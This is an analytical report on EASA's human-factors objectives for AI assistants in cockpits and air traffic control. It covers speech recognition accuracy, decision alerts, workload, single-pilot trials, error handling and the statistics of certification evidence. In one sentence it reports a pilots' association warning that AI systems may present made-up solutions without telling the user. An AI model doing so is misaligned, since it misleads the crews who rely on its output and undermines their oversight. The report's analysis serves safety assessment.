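Under HF-25, the system should automatically adapt the mode of interaction to the user's state, the situation and perceived preferences. EASA wants the system to propose each change first and let the user refuse it. That is wise, given that CS 25.1302 requires predictable behaviour. A pilot who expects to hear a message may miss it if it appears on a screen instead.

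### How much speech recognition gets wrong

Engineers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number spoken. In 2024, van Doorn and colleagues adapted OpenAI's Whisper model to air traffic control. The adapted model's error rate was 1.17 per cent on ATCOSIM, which contains clean recordings of controllers in simulations, and 13.5 per cent on ATCO2, which contains real radio traffic.

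If errors were independent, a 12-word instruction would be entirely correct 87 per cent of the time at the lower error rate and 18 per cent at the higher one. In practice errors cluster in bad transmissions, so the second figure is too low. Many errors are also harmless, such as missing "good day", but hearing "five thousand" for "four thousand" could put two aircraft at the same altitude. The error rate for call signs and instructions is therefore more informative than the rate for all words. In a challenge that Airbus ran in 2018, the best team had a word error rate of 7.6 per cent but scored only 82.4 per cent on identifying call signs, on a measure that combines missed and false detections.

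These figures predate the latest models, which presumably do better. They also come from radio traffic, whereas a pilot talking to Proxima would use a headset microphone. That would avoid radio interference, but the pilot's voice might be strained and an alarm might be sounding in the background. An applicant would have to measure errors under those conditions. Designers can reduce both errors and their consequences. A system can reject a call sign that isn't in the sector, and it can display its interpretation of what it heard before acting, as HF-10 in effect requires.

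That safeguard is weaker when the system talks to someone outside the cockpit. In EASA's use case of an automatic taxiing system, the pilot can override everything except the spoken readback of the clearance to ground control, which the system sends without separate approval. A second message can correct a wrong readback, but the controller may already have relied on the first.

Language models have made it much easier to build systems that can converse with people. Andriuškevičius and Sun reported in 2024 that their best language-model agent resolved all but one of 120 simulated conflicts, with up to four aircraft at once, and explained its strategies in ordinary language. EASA wrote in the same year that Level 2B would probably need further breakthroughs in communication and reasoning. Models have improved so much since then that showing how often the dialogue goes wrong is now likely to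 be harder than building it. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that AI systems may present "made-up solutions" without telling the user. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 brings large language models into scope under strict limits on criticality.

### Judging a human decision under time pressure

Under Objective HF-07, which goes further than the others, the system should detect poor decision-making by the end user in a time-critical situation, then alert and assist the user. In the means of compliance, EASA lists take-off, landing and emergencies as examples of such situations for pilots, and busy traffic and immediate manoeuvres for controllers. The system should recognise the time pressure, predict the outcome of the decision, find a better option, and present it early enough for the user to act.

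Such a system might have saved lives at Kegworth, England, in January 1989 by telling the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737 that the vibration they felt was in the left engine. A fan blade had broken in that engine, but the crew shut down the right one. The vibration eased when they reduced power on the right engine, which seemed to confirm their choice, although the vibration gauge indicated the left one. The left engine failed on the approach, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

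EASA is careful about what counts as a poor decision. It says a decision "can only be judged" by the information available to the person making it and the goals they have to balance, and it accepts that most decisions needn't be perfect because later ones can correct them. But the means of compliance calls for a "more optimal suggestion", which is a much lower threshold because a decision can be good enough without being the best.

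A system could have at least three grounds for an alert, and they differ in strength:

- The decision breaks an agreed rule. Many airlines require a go-around if the aircraft isn't stable at 1,000 feet. If Proxima's pilot is 25 knots too fast at that height and continues, the system needs no judgement of its own, and conventional software could make the check.
- The user seems to lack a fact, as at Kegworth. By EASA's standard, the decision may not even be poor, since a person can decide reasonably on incomplete information. The system can supply the fact and leave the judgement to the pilot.
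- The model predicts a better outcome from another choice. This is the weakest ground, because the model may be the one that is wrong.

How strongly a disagreement suggests that the pilot is wrong depends on whether the pilot or the system is more accurate. Suppose they choose between two options, the pilot is right in 95 per cent of cases and the system in 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 decisions, they disagree 140 times, and the pilot is right in 95 of these. An alert at every disagreement would be wrong about two times in three. If the system were right in 98 per cent of cases, there would be 68 disagreements and the system would be right in 49, or 72 per cent. To justify alerts on this ground, an applicant first has to show that the system makes better decisions than pilots in the rare and hurried situations the objective is about. Average accuracy on ordinary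 flights wouldn't show that.

Because poor decisions are rare, there are more false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 time-critical decisions are poor, and that the system objects to 90 of them and to 5 per cent of the good ones. It will give 585 alerts, of which 495 are false. If pilots correct their decision after every justified alert, the system improves safety only if the average false alarm causes less than 18 per cent of the harm that a justified alert prevents. If pilots act on only half of the justified alerts, the limit falls to 9 per cent.

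False alarms teach people to ignore later alerts, waste seconds when a person has few to spare, and can lead someone to abandon a good decision. If Proxima wrongly calls for a go-around, a lone pilot without an autopilot has to fly a demanding manoeuvre and then repeat the whole approach. That is still better than running off the end of a runway, so the acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what the system is meant to prevent.

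The time available also limits argument between pilot and system. At 140 knots on a normal approach path, an aircraft at 1,000 feet is about 80 seconds from touchdown, which is enough for a short warning and a decision. On take-off, a pilot may have only a second or two to stop safely, and an argument then could be worse than either stopping or continuing. Airliners already suppress many alerts during part of the take-off for this reason. HF-07 would therefore be easier to defend if it applied only to decisions that are hard to reverse, where a rule or a missing fact supports the alert and there is still time to act.

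### Stress in the voice and the AI Act

Under HF-07, EASA suggests using voice stress to recognise a time-critical situation and to recognise that someone may be deciding too quickly. Proxima's possible inputs are much broader, and include facial expressions, pupil diameter, skin conductivity, grip strength, heart activity, brain activity and "emotions".

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as the voice or face, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban is separate from the requirements for high-risk systems that Article 108 carries over into aviation. A recital to the Act states that physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions, and mentions systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots to prevent accidents. Measuring a pilot's blink rate to detect drowsiness is therefore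 outside the ban.

Stress is less clear because it is partly physical and partly emotional. Guidelines from the European Commission, also published in February 2025, limit the safety exception to protecting life and health, which rules out general monitoring of stress levels at work. An applicant should probably assume that voice-stress detection counts as inferring an emotion and rely on the exception. The argument for applying it to HF-07 is fairly strong, because the purpose is to prevent an accident in the next few minutes. It would fail if the airline used the same measurements to compare pilots or to decide who gets promoted.

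EASA wants the system to record the data needed to explain its behaviour afterwards, so if stress in a pilot's voice triggered an alert, the system would need to record the stress values. Rules like those for cockpit voice recordings could restrict the use of these values to safety investigations. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that pilots' data should be protected from punitive use and used only with their collective consent. In EASA's survey on AI ethics, 93.1 per cent of respondents saw a need to regulate the monitoring of pilots' physiological data, according to slides published by ICAO.

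An applicant can avoid the legal question by not using voice stress, which EASA offers only as one possible sign, alongside the phase of flight and the rate at which the user operates the system. Voice stress is also a poor sign of a bad decision. A pilot who has just lost the autopilot on the way into Frankfurt may sound stressed while doing everything right. The crew at Kegworth could have sounded calm as they shut down the wrong engine.

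## Workload, human error and system failure

Every question, proposal or correction from a virtual co-pilot takes some of the pilot's attention, even if the system is meant to save work. Workload is a task's demands relative to a person's available capacity, so it can rise because there is more to do or the person is tired. A pilot who needs 50 seconds of every minute for essential tasks has time for only one ten-second message per minute.

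Workload can also be too low. In what researchers call underload, people have so little to do that their attention drifts, and they may be slow to notice a problem. AI can cause both underload and overload. An assistant that handled the quiet parts of a flight and handed back the difficult ones would leave the pilot with too little to do for hours and too much for a few minutes.

### How to measure workload

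The most common way to measure workload is to ask people to rate it. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), from 1988, has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, people also choose which scale in each pair contributed more to their workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times they choose it across the 15 pairs. The shorter "raw" version has no weights.

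The choice of version can change the score. Suppose a pilot rates mental demand and time pressure 8 out of 10 and the other four scales 2. The raw average is 4.0. If the pilot picks mental demand in all five of its comparisons and time pressure in four, the weighted average is 5.6. Researchers have no agreed score above which workload becomes unsafe, so they mostly use NASA-TLX to compare one condition with another.

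Mistakes in filling out the form can also distort ratings. In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) used the raw version with nine pilots who each flew an Airbus A350 simulator alone for part of a flight. One pilot rated his performance 10 for the part he flew alone and 0 for the part after his colleague returned. The researchers think he probably made a mistake on the form. His 0 lowers the average performance rating for the second part from 8.6 to 7.6.

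Workload ratings also do not reliably show whether a pilot made an error. One of the nine pilots selected an airport that had closed, yet he rated mental demand at 6.0, well below the highest rating of 8.5, and his performance at 7 out of 10.

A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. For example, a pilot flies an approach and presses a button whenever a tone sounds. If the average response takes 0.5 seconds without an assistant and 0.9 seconds with it, the assistant is probably taking up some of the pilot's attention. But pressing the button adds to the workload it is meant to measure, and a sensible pilot will ignore the tone when the approach gets difficult. Researchers can reduce this problem by using a task that is already part of the job, such as answering routine radio calls.

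Heart rate, pupil size, brain activity and skin conductance also change with mental effort, and sensors can record them without interrupting the operator. But light also affects pupil size and fear affects heart rate, so a change in these signals rarely has only one possible explanation. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, question whether eye tracking is reliable in all lighting conditions or with sunglasses, and expect pilots to reject intrusive sensors. Controllers, unlike pilots, work in steady light. *Report on the methodology of Human factors countermeasures for HMI and UX* (2025) describes a European project that measures controllers' stress and mental load from brain activity and skin conductance, to help design systems that adapt to the controller's state.

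### How certification sets the minimum crew

EASA's code for large aeroplanes deals with workload mainly through the number of pilots. CS 25.1523 requires the minimum crew to be sufficient for safe operation, given each member's workload, how easily they can reach and use the controls, and the kind of operation. Appendix D to the code divides the work into six functions: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, operating and monitoring the engines and systems, and making command decisions. It also lists ten workload factors, such as the urgency and complexity of procedures, the mental effort of diagnosing faults, and the possibility of a pilot becoming incapacitated.

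There is no numerical pass mark for workload, and applicants usually compare the new aeroplane with one whose workload is already known from service. They may begin with a time-line analysis, which divides the time tasks need by the time available. Trained pilots then assess their workload while flying realistic schedules that include bad weather, busy traffic, equipment failures and an incapacitated colleague.

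Time-line analysis suits visible actions such as pressing buttons and entering data, and can easily overstate how much work an AI assistant saves. If a crew has 48 seconds of work in one minute, and the assistant removes 20 seconds of typing but adds 15 seconds of silent checking, the crew still has 43 seconds of work. An analysis that counts only visible actions would miss the checking and give a figure of 28 seconds.

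CS 25.1523 is also a rather coarse test. A manufacturer that adds a diversion assistant to a two-pilot aeroplane would have to show that two pilots are still enough. It could probably do so even if the assistant slightly increased workload during the crew's busiest minutes, because two pilots normally have some capacity to spare.

### Where workload appears in the AI guidance

In Issue 02, EASA lists workload management among the themes of human factors for AI, but gives it no separate subsection or objective. It briefly mentions workload where it discusses systems that explain a result (EXP-13), compare plans (HF-05) or change their mode of interaction (HF-25). The means of compliance for HF-26 includes a simple interface that keeps "cognitive load" low. EASA does not ask the applicant in any of these passages to measure workload with and without the system.

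The later drafts may not change this. EASA's summary of the NPA and its announcement of Proposed Issue 03 don't mention workload, and neither do the four topics that 120magl lists under the NPA's specification on human-centred design. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA describes a workable human role in terms of training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. The drafts may still contain a detailed provision on workload that these short summaries leave out.

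The gap matters less in cockpits, where CS 25.1302 and CS 25.1523 still apply, than in control rooms, which have no equivalent rules. A useful objective would be to compare workload with and without the AI system during the busiest period, the quietest period, and the few minutes after the system fails. An average over a whole shift could hide a problem in any of these periods.

### Doing less and monitoring more

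AI can reduce workload. Controllers who speak an instruction to a pilot often have to enter it into their own system as well. In 2016, Helmke and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center reported that speech recognition cut the work of keeping these entries up to date to a third. But the controller then has to notice when the software mishears an altitude, which would not be necessary if the controller typed the number.

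*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a EUROCONTROL paper, describes a tower assistant for a controller who runs an airport remotely. The assistant carries out repetitive tasks and can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. The controller monitors the traffic and steps in when something unusual happens, such as an aircraft failing to leave the runway. The assistant therefore removes the easiest part of the job and leaves the controller to monitor traffic and handle the hardest situations, with no active work in between to prepare for them.

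People doing long monitoring tasks in laboratories often report high workload and stress, even though the tasks involve almost no manual work. Metzger and Parasuraman found in 2001 that controllers were also worse at detecting conflicts in heavy traffic when they only monitored the aircraft than when they controlled them. A manufacturer could therefore report accurately that its assistant had halved the number of actions per hour, even if the assistant had made the controller's job harder.

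### One pilot alone in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one of an airliner's two pilots sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the whole flight. EASA commissioned a study of both from a group led by the Dutch and German aerospace research centres. The researchers took more than 20 situations that two pilots handle today, from a change of altitude to a fire, and worked out what would change with one pilot at the controls. They also reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator trials.

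Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, describe the trial that came closest to a real night flight. Five crews arrived at an A320 simulator at three in the morning. The captain later flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit. For two crews, this lasted the planned 2.5 hours, and an engine fire followed 40 minutes later. These are the average ratings of those two captains:

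| Rating | Start of the solo period | After 90 minutes alone | After the engine fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (1 to 5) | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Sleepiness (1 to 9) | 5.0 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

These ratings, the lowest possible for workload and nearly the highest for sleepiness, show underload. For the other three crews, an airport closure ended the solo period after 67 minutes, and the engine caught fire three minutes later. An hour into the solo period, their captains' average workload rating was 1.7. After the fire, it was 4.0. A rating of 4 means that less important tasks are suffering and the person couldn't continue at that level for very long.

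Four of the five captains reported high levels of fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. However, the crews whose first officer had just woken up completed the urgent steps about as fast as the others. In one of these crews, the first officer judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work.

The researchers had planned to test ten crews twice each but recruited only five and tested each once, so they could not test whether any difference was statistically significant. The pilots were not allowed coffee or snacks, and said this probably made them more tired.

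In one scenario of the A350 trial, a passenger fell ill and steadily worsened, and the lone pilot had to decide when to call the other pilot back. Some called after about 12 minutes, and one waited 38. Rutten and colleagues report that the pilots who called early had a lower workload. The median rating for mental demand was 3.0 out of 10 while the pilots were alone and 4.0 after their colleagues returned, so most coped well. But when two hydraulic systems failed in another scenario, the lone pilot's workload could become high, and the pilots considered a working autopilot essential for completing all the recovery steps alone.

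A colleague who is called back may also be unable to help right away, because people think less clearly just after waking. This effect, known as sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. In the A350 trial, the returning pilot had to wait 15 minutes before taking part in decisions or touching the controls. During the medical scenario, the returning pilot acted sooner in five of the nine crews, although nobody had actually been asleep. Pilots seem unlikely to follow such a rule in a real emergency.

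Incapacitation was the other main concern. In a 1971 study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. A cabin crew member who looked in every 15 minutes would take 7.5 minutes on average, assuming they recognised the problem at once. Sensors would be faster in some cases, but the researchers found no instrument that could detect all forms of incapacitation. A co-pilot can also notice an odd remark or a change in skin colour, and ask what is wrong.

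Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that one pilot in the cruise is as safe as two. Among other problems, they found no replacement for the second pilot's cross-checks. They did not conclude that the idea is unsafe. The manufacturers had not provided details of the cockpit systems they were developing, so the researchers could not judge how much those systems would help.

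EASA decided to concentrate its rulemaking on advanced cockpit technology for flights with two pilots. It might consider new types of operation later, but only if experience with two pilots shows that the technology improves safety. EASA described the result as in line with expectations, whereas Dubois, in Aviation Week's *Daily Memo* column, called the report a change of heart. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argues that automation can make two pilots safer but can't make up for removing one.

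EASA's decision is cautious, and it also lets operators gather evidence. With two pilots on board, someone can catch the mistakes an AI assistant makes in service, and the operator can count them.

### How EASA expects errors to change

The final part of EASA's human-factors guidance, Objectives HF-26 to HF-34, covers errors and failures. EASA expects AI to introduce new kinds of human error through over-reliance, decisions too complex for the user to follow, biased data, unfamiliar failures, new interfaces and lack of transparency. The guidance then goes through the usual categories of error, with illustrative examples involving Proxima.

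| Type of error | What EASA expects with AI | Possible case with Proxima |
|---|---|---|
| Commission: doing the wrong thing | More likely at each step from Level 1B to 2B, as users accept wrong results without evaluating them | The pilot accepts a descent that starts too late |
| Omission: leaving something out | Users may think a task belongs to the system when it is theirs | The pilot waits for Proxima to set the flaps |
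| Slip: meaning the right thing but doing another | More important, because users have more outputs to acknowledge and approve | The pilot presses "accept" instead of "reject" |
| Lapse: forgetting | No improvement; users may stop looking for information they think the system has | The pilot forgets to check the latest weather |
| Mistake: following a wrong plan | May increase if users misunderstand or misapply the system's solutions | The pilot uses advice for a wet runway on an icy one |

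These categories overlap. Commission and omission describe what the person did or didn't do, while slips, lapses and mistakes describe what went wrong mentally. A pilot who forgets to set the flaps has made both a lapse and an omission. An applicant who counts errors in a simulator trial should therefore use one scheme to avoid counting the same event twice.

EASA's remark about slips is the most useful in the list because it shows that human oversight can itself introduce errors. If pilots confirm 50 of the system's actions on every flight and press the wrong button once in 1,000 times, an airline with 1,000 flights a day will have 50 slips a day. Most will be harmless, but each extra confirmation adds to the total. It therefore makes sense to ask for confirmation only when the pilot has a real decision to make.

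The same passage contains the doubtful statement that CS 25.1302 excludes slips. The existing rule excludes only errors in manual flying, so it already covers a slip such as pressing the wrong button on a display.

Under HF-26, the applicant should minimise the likelihood of errors caused by the design. EASA wants a team that includes at least a data scientist, domain experts, ethicists and user-experience designers. It doesn't name a human-factors specialist, which seems odd for this objective. Most of its advice is sound but would suit any software: a simple layout, familiar terms, feedback, and tests with a wide range of users. For example, users shouldn't have to remember a number from one field to type it into another.

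### Human-AI resource management

Airlines train pilots in crew resource management, which means making good use of all available people, equipment and procedures. It includes communication, decision-making and teamwork. EASA proposes "human-AI resource management" as the counterpart for people who work with AI. Under Objective HF-27, the applicant should minimise errors in human-AI resource management.

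EASA gives six examples of what can go wrong: the user may not follow the agreed division of tasks, teamwork may break down, cross-checks may be incomplete, the user and the system may misunderstand each other, their representations of the situation may differ, and it may be unclear who decides. For most of these, EASA refers to other objectives or asks the applicant to make the division of tasks clear. For the last, it says only that a Level 2B system can argue for the outcome it prefers, which is more a cause of the problem than a remedy.

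HF-27, which covers cross-checks, is much stricter than the other demands. If an AI system replaces a human team member, the applicant should review procedures to ensure they are at least as effective as with two people. Nobody could show that one pilot in the cruise would meet a very similar standard. Proxima, which is meant for a single pilot throughout the flight, would presumably fail HF-27 today unless its designers found a substitute for the second pilot's checks.

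Another difficulty with the analogy is that an AI system can't learn on the job, because its trained model is frozen at approval. In a human crew, both pilots take the training, and a captain who ignores colleagues can learn to listen. In a human-AI team, the human has to do all the adapting, so designers have to prevent the problems that a crew would sort out in a debriefing.

### Tolerating and correcting errors

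Under Objective HF-28, the system should tolerate the user's errors, which EASA explains as continuing to perform as intended despite them. The intended behaviour is clear enough when the pilot types a letter where a number belongs, but less clear when the pilot asks Proxima to lower the landing gear at too high a speed. The system could refuse, ask for confirmation or comply, and a designer could describe any of these as intended. As with an unanswered cross-check, the applicant would have to decide which response is safest for each command.

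Under HF-29, there should be opportunities to detect errors, and under HF-30, the system should inform the user efficiently once it detects one. EASA suggests showing or reading back an input before acting on it, displaying error messages, and comparing what the user does with what usually happens. In its example, an aircraft enters the busy airspace around an airport and the pilot doesn't change radio frequency when expected, so the system points this out. The user should then be able to correct the error, confirm the new value, and try again if it is still wrong.

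AI could add something new through the third suggestion. A format check can reject "4O00", which contains a letter O, but will accept 5,000 feet when the controller said 4,000. A system that had monitored the radio could compare the two and flag the mismatch. But it might also flag unusual but correct inputs, which are most common when a flight isn't going to plan and the pilot is busy.

EASA also wants the system to log users' errors so that the applicant can find patterns and improve the design. If the model is frozen, changing it requires a new version and probably a new approval, so pilots may have to work with a known source of error for some time. Until then, the operator could warn them about it in training.

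### When the AI system fails

Objectives HF-31 to HF-34 cover failures of the system itself. The system should diagnose the failure and present the relevant information, including what went wrong, why, and how it affects the results (HF-31). It should also propose a solution (HF-32), help the user carry it out (HF-33), and inform the user that it keeps logs of failures (HF-34).

Some of the means of compliance seem better suited to office work than to flight. Under HF-32, users should learn when normal service is likely to resume and where they can seek support. This may help a maintenance engineer, but a pilot on final approach needs to know what still works and what to do next. EASA also mentions backup systems and manual procedures, which are more relevant in flight.

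A harder case, familiar from HF-06, is a system that runs normally but gives a wrong answer. Suppose that on another night in the diversion example, Eastport reports a wet runway. In the training data, "wet" always meant a thin film of water, but this time the runway has deep puddles. The assistant recommends Eastport with 97 per cent confidence. None of the monitors reacts, because a wet runway is within the operational design domain, the airport is within range and the confidence is high.

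The software has detected no failure, so it has none to diagnose under HF-31, no solution to propose or carry out under HF-32 and HF-33, and nothing to record in the failure log. HF-28 to HF-30 don't help either, because the user hasn't made an error. The applicant could meet all of these objectives and the crew would still land on a runway with too little grip.

Elsewhere in Issue 02, EASA suggests monitoring the model's output in real time and switching to a conventional backup if necessary. But conventional software that calculated the landing distance from the same runway report would make the same error as the assistant. A report of poor braking from an aircraft that had just landed would reveal the error.

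Systems without AI can also fail in this way. Rutten and colleagues note that the hardest malfunctions to detect are those that produce wrong but believable data without a warning, such as a false position from a manipulated GPS signal. Detecting them depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness, and the captains in the A320 trial were becoming less alert after 90 minutes alone.

Good monitoring can make the remaining errors harder for pilots to spot. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and the monitors flag 80 of them along with 200 of the right ones. Of the 9,720 recommendations without a warning, 20 are wrong, or one in 486. The monitors have made the system much safer, but a pilot might use it for years without encountering an unflagged error. Simulator training should include unflagged errors so that pilots don't learn to treat the absence of a warning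 as proof that a recommendation is right.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls also lost their protection against stalling. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aeroplane climbed and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The aeroplane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and everyone on board died. The French investigators concluded that the crew never identified the stall.

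Unlike the confident model, this automation, which contained no machine learning, detected the problem and stopped. But its messages to the crew were poor by the standard of HF-31. They indicated that the autopilot had disconnected and that the flight controls had changed mode, but none clearly stated that the airspeeds disagreed. The crew noticed within seconds that the speeds were wrong, but had to work out the rest themselves. A message such as "Airspeed unreliable, autopilot off, stall protection lost" would have given them the cause and the consequences together.

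Under HF-32, the system would also propose a solution. The crew did not carry out the existing procedure for unreliable airspeed, which relies on setting a known pitch and thrust. A prompt to hold the nose at a stated angle might well have saved the flight. But the accident also shows how a proposal can do harm. The flight director, which displays bars for the pilot to follow, disappeared and came back several times, and its bars sometimes indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The investigators thought this might have encouraged the pilot's inputs. After a failure, a system should therefore base its proposals only on data that the failure has not affected, and otherwise remove its guidance until the crew asks for it back.

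The stall warning had a similar flaw. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the software then treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again. The crew could easily have thought the silence meant that the situation was improving. HF-31 covers the diagnosis of a failure, but designers should also consider what users will infer when a message disappears.

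Under HF-33, the system acts on its solution after the user confirms it, which may be too slow for a sudden handover. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, being startled usually disrupts a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds, nearly half of the time between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning. A European project has developed a prototype AI assistant that directs the startled pilot to the instruments that matter. A simpler remedy is for the automation to hold a safe pitch and thrust until the pilot deliberately takes over. The later Airbus A350 can also replace unreliable airspeeds with an estimate from other data, which avoids some handovers.

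When the captain returned to the cockpit, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aeroplane was falling and the two other pilots could not explain what was happening. Crews in the A320 trial also reported difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest. An applicant testing a Level 2 system should therefore include a failure that arrives without warning after a long quiet period, preferably with one pilot out of the cockpit, because almost any handover will look safe if the crew starts the test alert and expecting trouble. The test should measure how long the remaining pilot takes to make the first correct control input.

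## Whether the objectives can be evidenced, and how this differs from cockpit certification

Most of EASA's human-factors objectives don't set a threshold that applicants must meet. For example, an applicant can measure how long a pilot takes to make the first correct control input after a failure, but EASA doesn't say how short that time must be. How much this matters depends on whether the applicant has to show that they made a reasoned choice, that the system can do something, or that people understand or act differently as a result.

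### Choices, capabilities and effects on people

| What the applicant has to show | Examples | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A documented choice | Which outputs need explaining (EXP-10), how much detail to give (EXP-13), when to give it (EXP-15) | Design records and the reasons behind them |
| A machine capability | Checking inputs against the operational design domain (EXP-05), requesting a cross-check (HF-04), changing the division of tasks (HF-09) | Repeated technical tests |
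| An effect on people | Users understand an explanation (EXP-11), can judge a result from it (EXP-12), share awareness of the situation with the system (HF-03) | Trials with representative users |

For EXP-15, the maker of the diversion assistant could submit a list of outputs that states how soon the crew must act on each one, when its explanation appears and why. An assessor would check that the list is complete, that pilots helped to write it and that the software follows it. The assessor should also check the assumptions about time. If the list allows crews 30 seconds to choose an airport but crews in the simulator choose after 12 seconds, an explanation that appears after 15 seconds is too late, however well the applicant documented it. EASA has not published a pass mark for the share of users who must get the explanation in time, so if an applicant proposed 95 per cent, there would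 be no EASA figure to compare it with.

HF-09 is mainly about what the machine can do. Suppose the pilot and the virtual co-pilot can hand over 12 tasks in either direction, giving 24 kinds of handover. Engineers could test each kind in normal conditions and with each of three problems: nobody answers, both sides ask for the task at once, or the software fails halfway. A computer can repeat these 96 tests thousands of times overnight with different timings. The assessor would want to see that no task ever had two owners or none. EASA doesn't say how long a handover may take or how often one may fail, but engineers can derive these limits from the task. For example, a two-second gap hardly matters on the radio but could matter a great deal in control of the flight path.

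These tests wouldn't show whether the pilot notices a handover. The same problem affects all of HF-03. EASA words it as an ability to build into the system, so an applicant might try to meet it by demonstrating a screen that shows the system's picture of the situation. But pilot and system share awareness only if the pilot has taken that picture in. An applicant would get better evidence by planting a discrepancy, such as a late change of runway that the pilot is likely to miss, and timing how long crews take to resolve it with and without the system's help. If 21 of 24 crews resolved it within 20 seconds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would be 68 to 97 per cent. EASA doesn't specify what share is required, which facts must match or how long a mismatch may last.

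In Issue 02, EASA says it will complete the anticipated means of compliance using research, certification projects and industry standards. It names one research project in particular, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). According to EASA's conference paper, MLEAP dealt with how well models generalise, how robust they are, and how complete and representative their data are. Those results should help applicants prove a machine's capabilities, but not its effects on people.

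### What 24 crews can prove

One can argue that nobody can certify effects on people. Without a threshold, no result counts as a failure. Trials are small because pilots and simulators are expensive, so they may miss the failures that matter most, which are rare. Users also change their habits as they get used to a system, and a new version of the model can make mistakes that did not appear in the trial.

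Suppose the assistant recommends an unsafe airport to each of 24 crews, and none of them accepts it. If every crew had the same chance *p* of accepting, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)²⁴. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or 11.7 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with crews accepting almost 12 per cent of such recommendations.

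| Independent trials with no unsafe acceptance | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that the rate of unsafe acceptance is below one in 1,000, an applicant needs about 3,000 trials with no unsafe acceptances. With one trial per session and four sessions a day, this would take one simulator 750 days, and using a different two-pilot crew for each trial would require 6,000 pilots. If one unsafe acceptance occurred, the applicant would need about 4,700 trials. In the 24-crew trial, one unsafe acceptance would raise the upper bound on the rate from 12 to 18 per cent.

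Giving each crew ten unsafe recommendations produces 240 results, but a careful crew tends to be careful every time, so the results aren't independent. A common correction divides the number of results by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of results per crew and ρ is the correlation between results from the same crew. If ρ is 0.3, the 240 results are equivalent to about 65 independent ones, and the bound is 4.5 per cent instead of 1.2 per cent. If no crew ever accepts an unsafe recommendation, the trial provides no information about ρ, and the applicant has to assume a value.

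A comparison with current practice would avoid an absolute pass mark and fit EASA's position that the introduction of AI "cannot lower safety expectations". But it would also require many crews. If crews decide correctly 90 per cent of the time with or without the assistant, an applicant would need about 450 crews in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the assistant makes them no more than five percentage points worse. Testing the same crews both ways would reduce the number, but they might learn from the first session.

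Testing more crews wouldn't show how people adapt to an assistant over time. People who have used an assistant for two years without seeing it fail may check it much less than newly trained users do, and no one has that much experience with it before it is approved.

Updates are a separate difficulty, because EASA's requirement to freeze the model at approval doesn't stop the manufacturer from replacing it with a better one later. Suppose version 1 of the assistant makes 100 errors a year, mostly in thunderstorms, and crews have learnt to check it then and catch 80 of them. Version 2 makes 50 errors, but they occur in snow, where crews trust it and catch only 10. The number of accepted errors would double from 20 to 40. Evidence that pilots can read the display would still be valid for version 2, but evidence that they catch the assistant's mistakes would no longer be.

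### How far the older approach carries over

CS 25.1302 has some of the same weaknesses. It sets no maximum error rate, its trials involve few pilots, and crews get used to conventional equipment too. The process works, as far as it does, because it aims to find design faults rather than measure error rates, and small trials are good at finding faults. If a label misleads one crew in four, a trial with 24 crews has a 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one that is misled. If it misleads one in 20, the chance is still 71 per cent. An experienced assessor can then work out why the crew went wrong and ask for a better label.

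This is a good answer for much of the AI guidance, including the wording of messages, the timing of explanations, speech, gestures and handovers. It is weaker on whether people catch wrong results. An analyst can list every mode of an autopilot selector and design scenarios around the ones pilots might confuse, but nobody can list every wrong recommendation a trained model might make, so the scenarios may leave out the ones crews would find most convincing. Applicants also can't rely much on similarity to approved designs, because there are hardly any to compare with. Structured judgement also depends on its assumptions being right, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed.

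It would be better to limit the safety assessment's claims about the crew to what a small trial can support. Twenty-four results with no unsafe recommendation accepted support a claim that crews reject at least 88 per cent of unsafe recommendations like those in the trial. If other evidence shows that the assistant makes an unsafe recommendation in no more than one diversion in 1,000, crews should accept an unsafe recommendation in no more than about one diversion in 8,500. That may be good enough for a function with a low assurance level. If the assessment needs crews to reject 999 out of 1,000 unsafe recommendations, no realistic trial will support that claim, and the applicant has to improve the model or add a conventional check.

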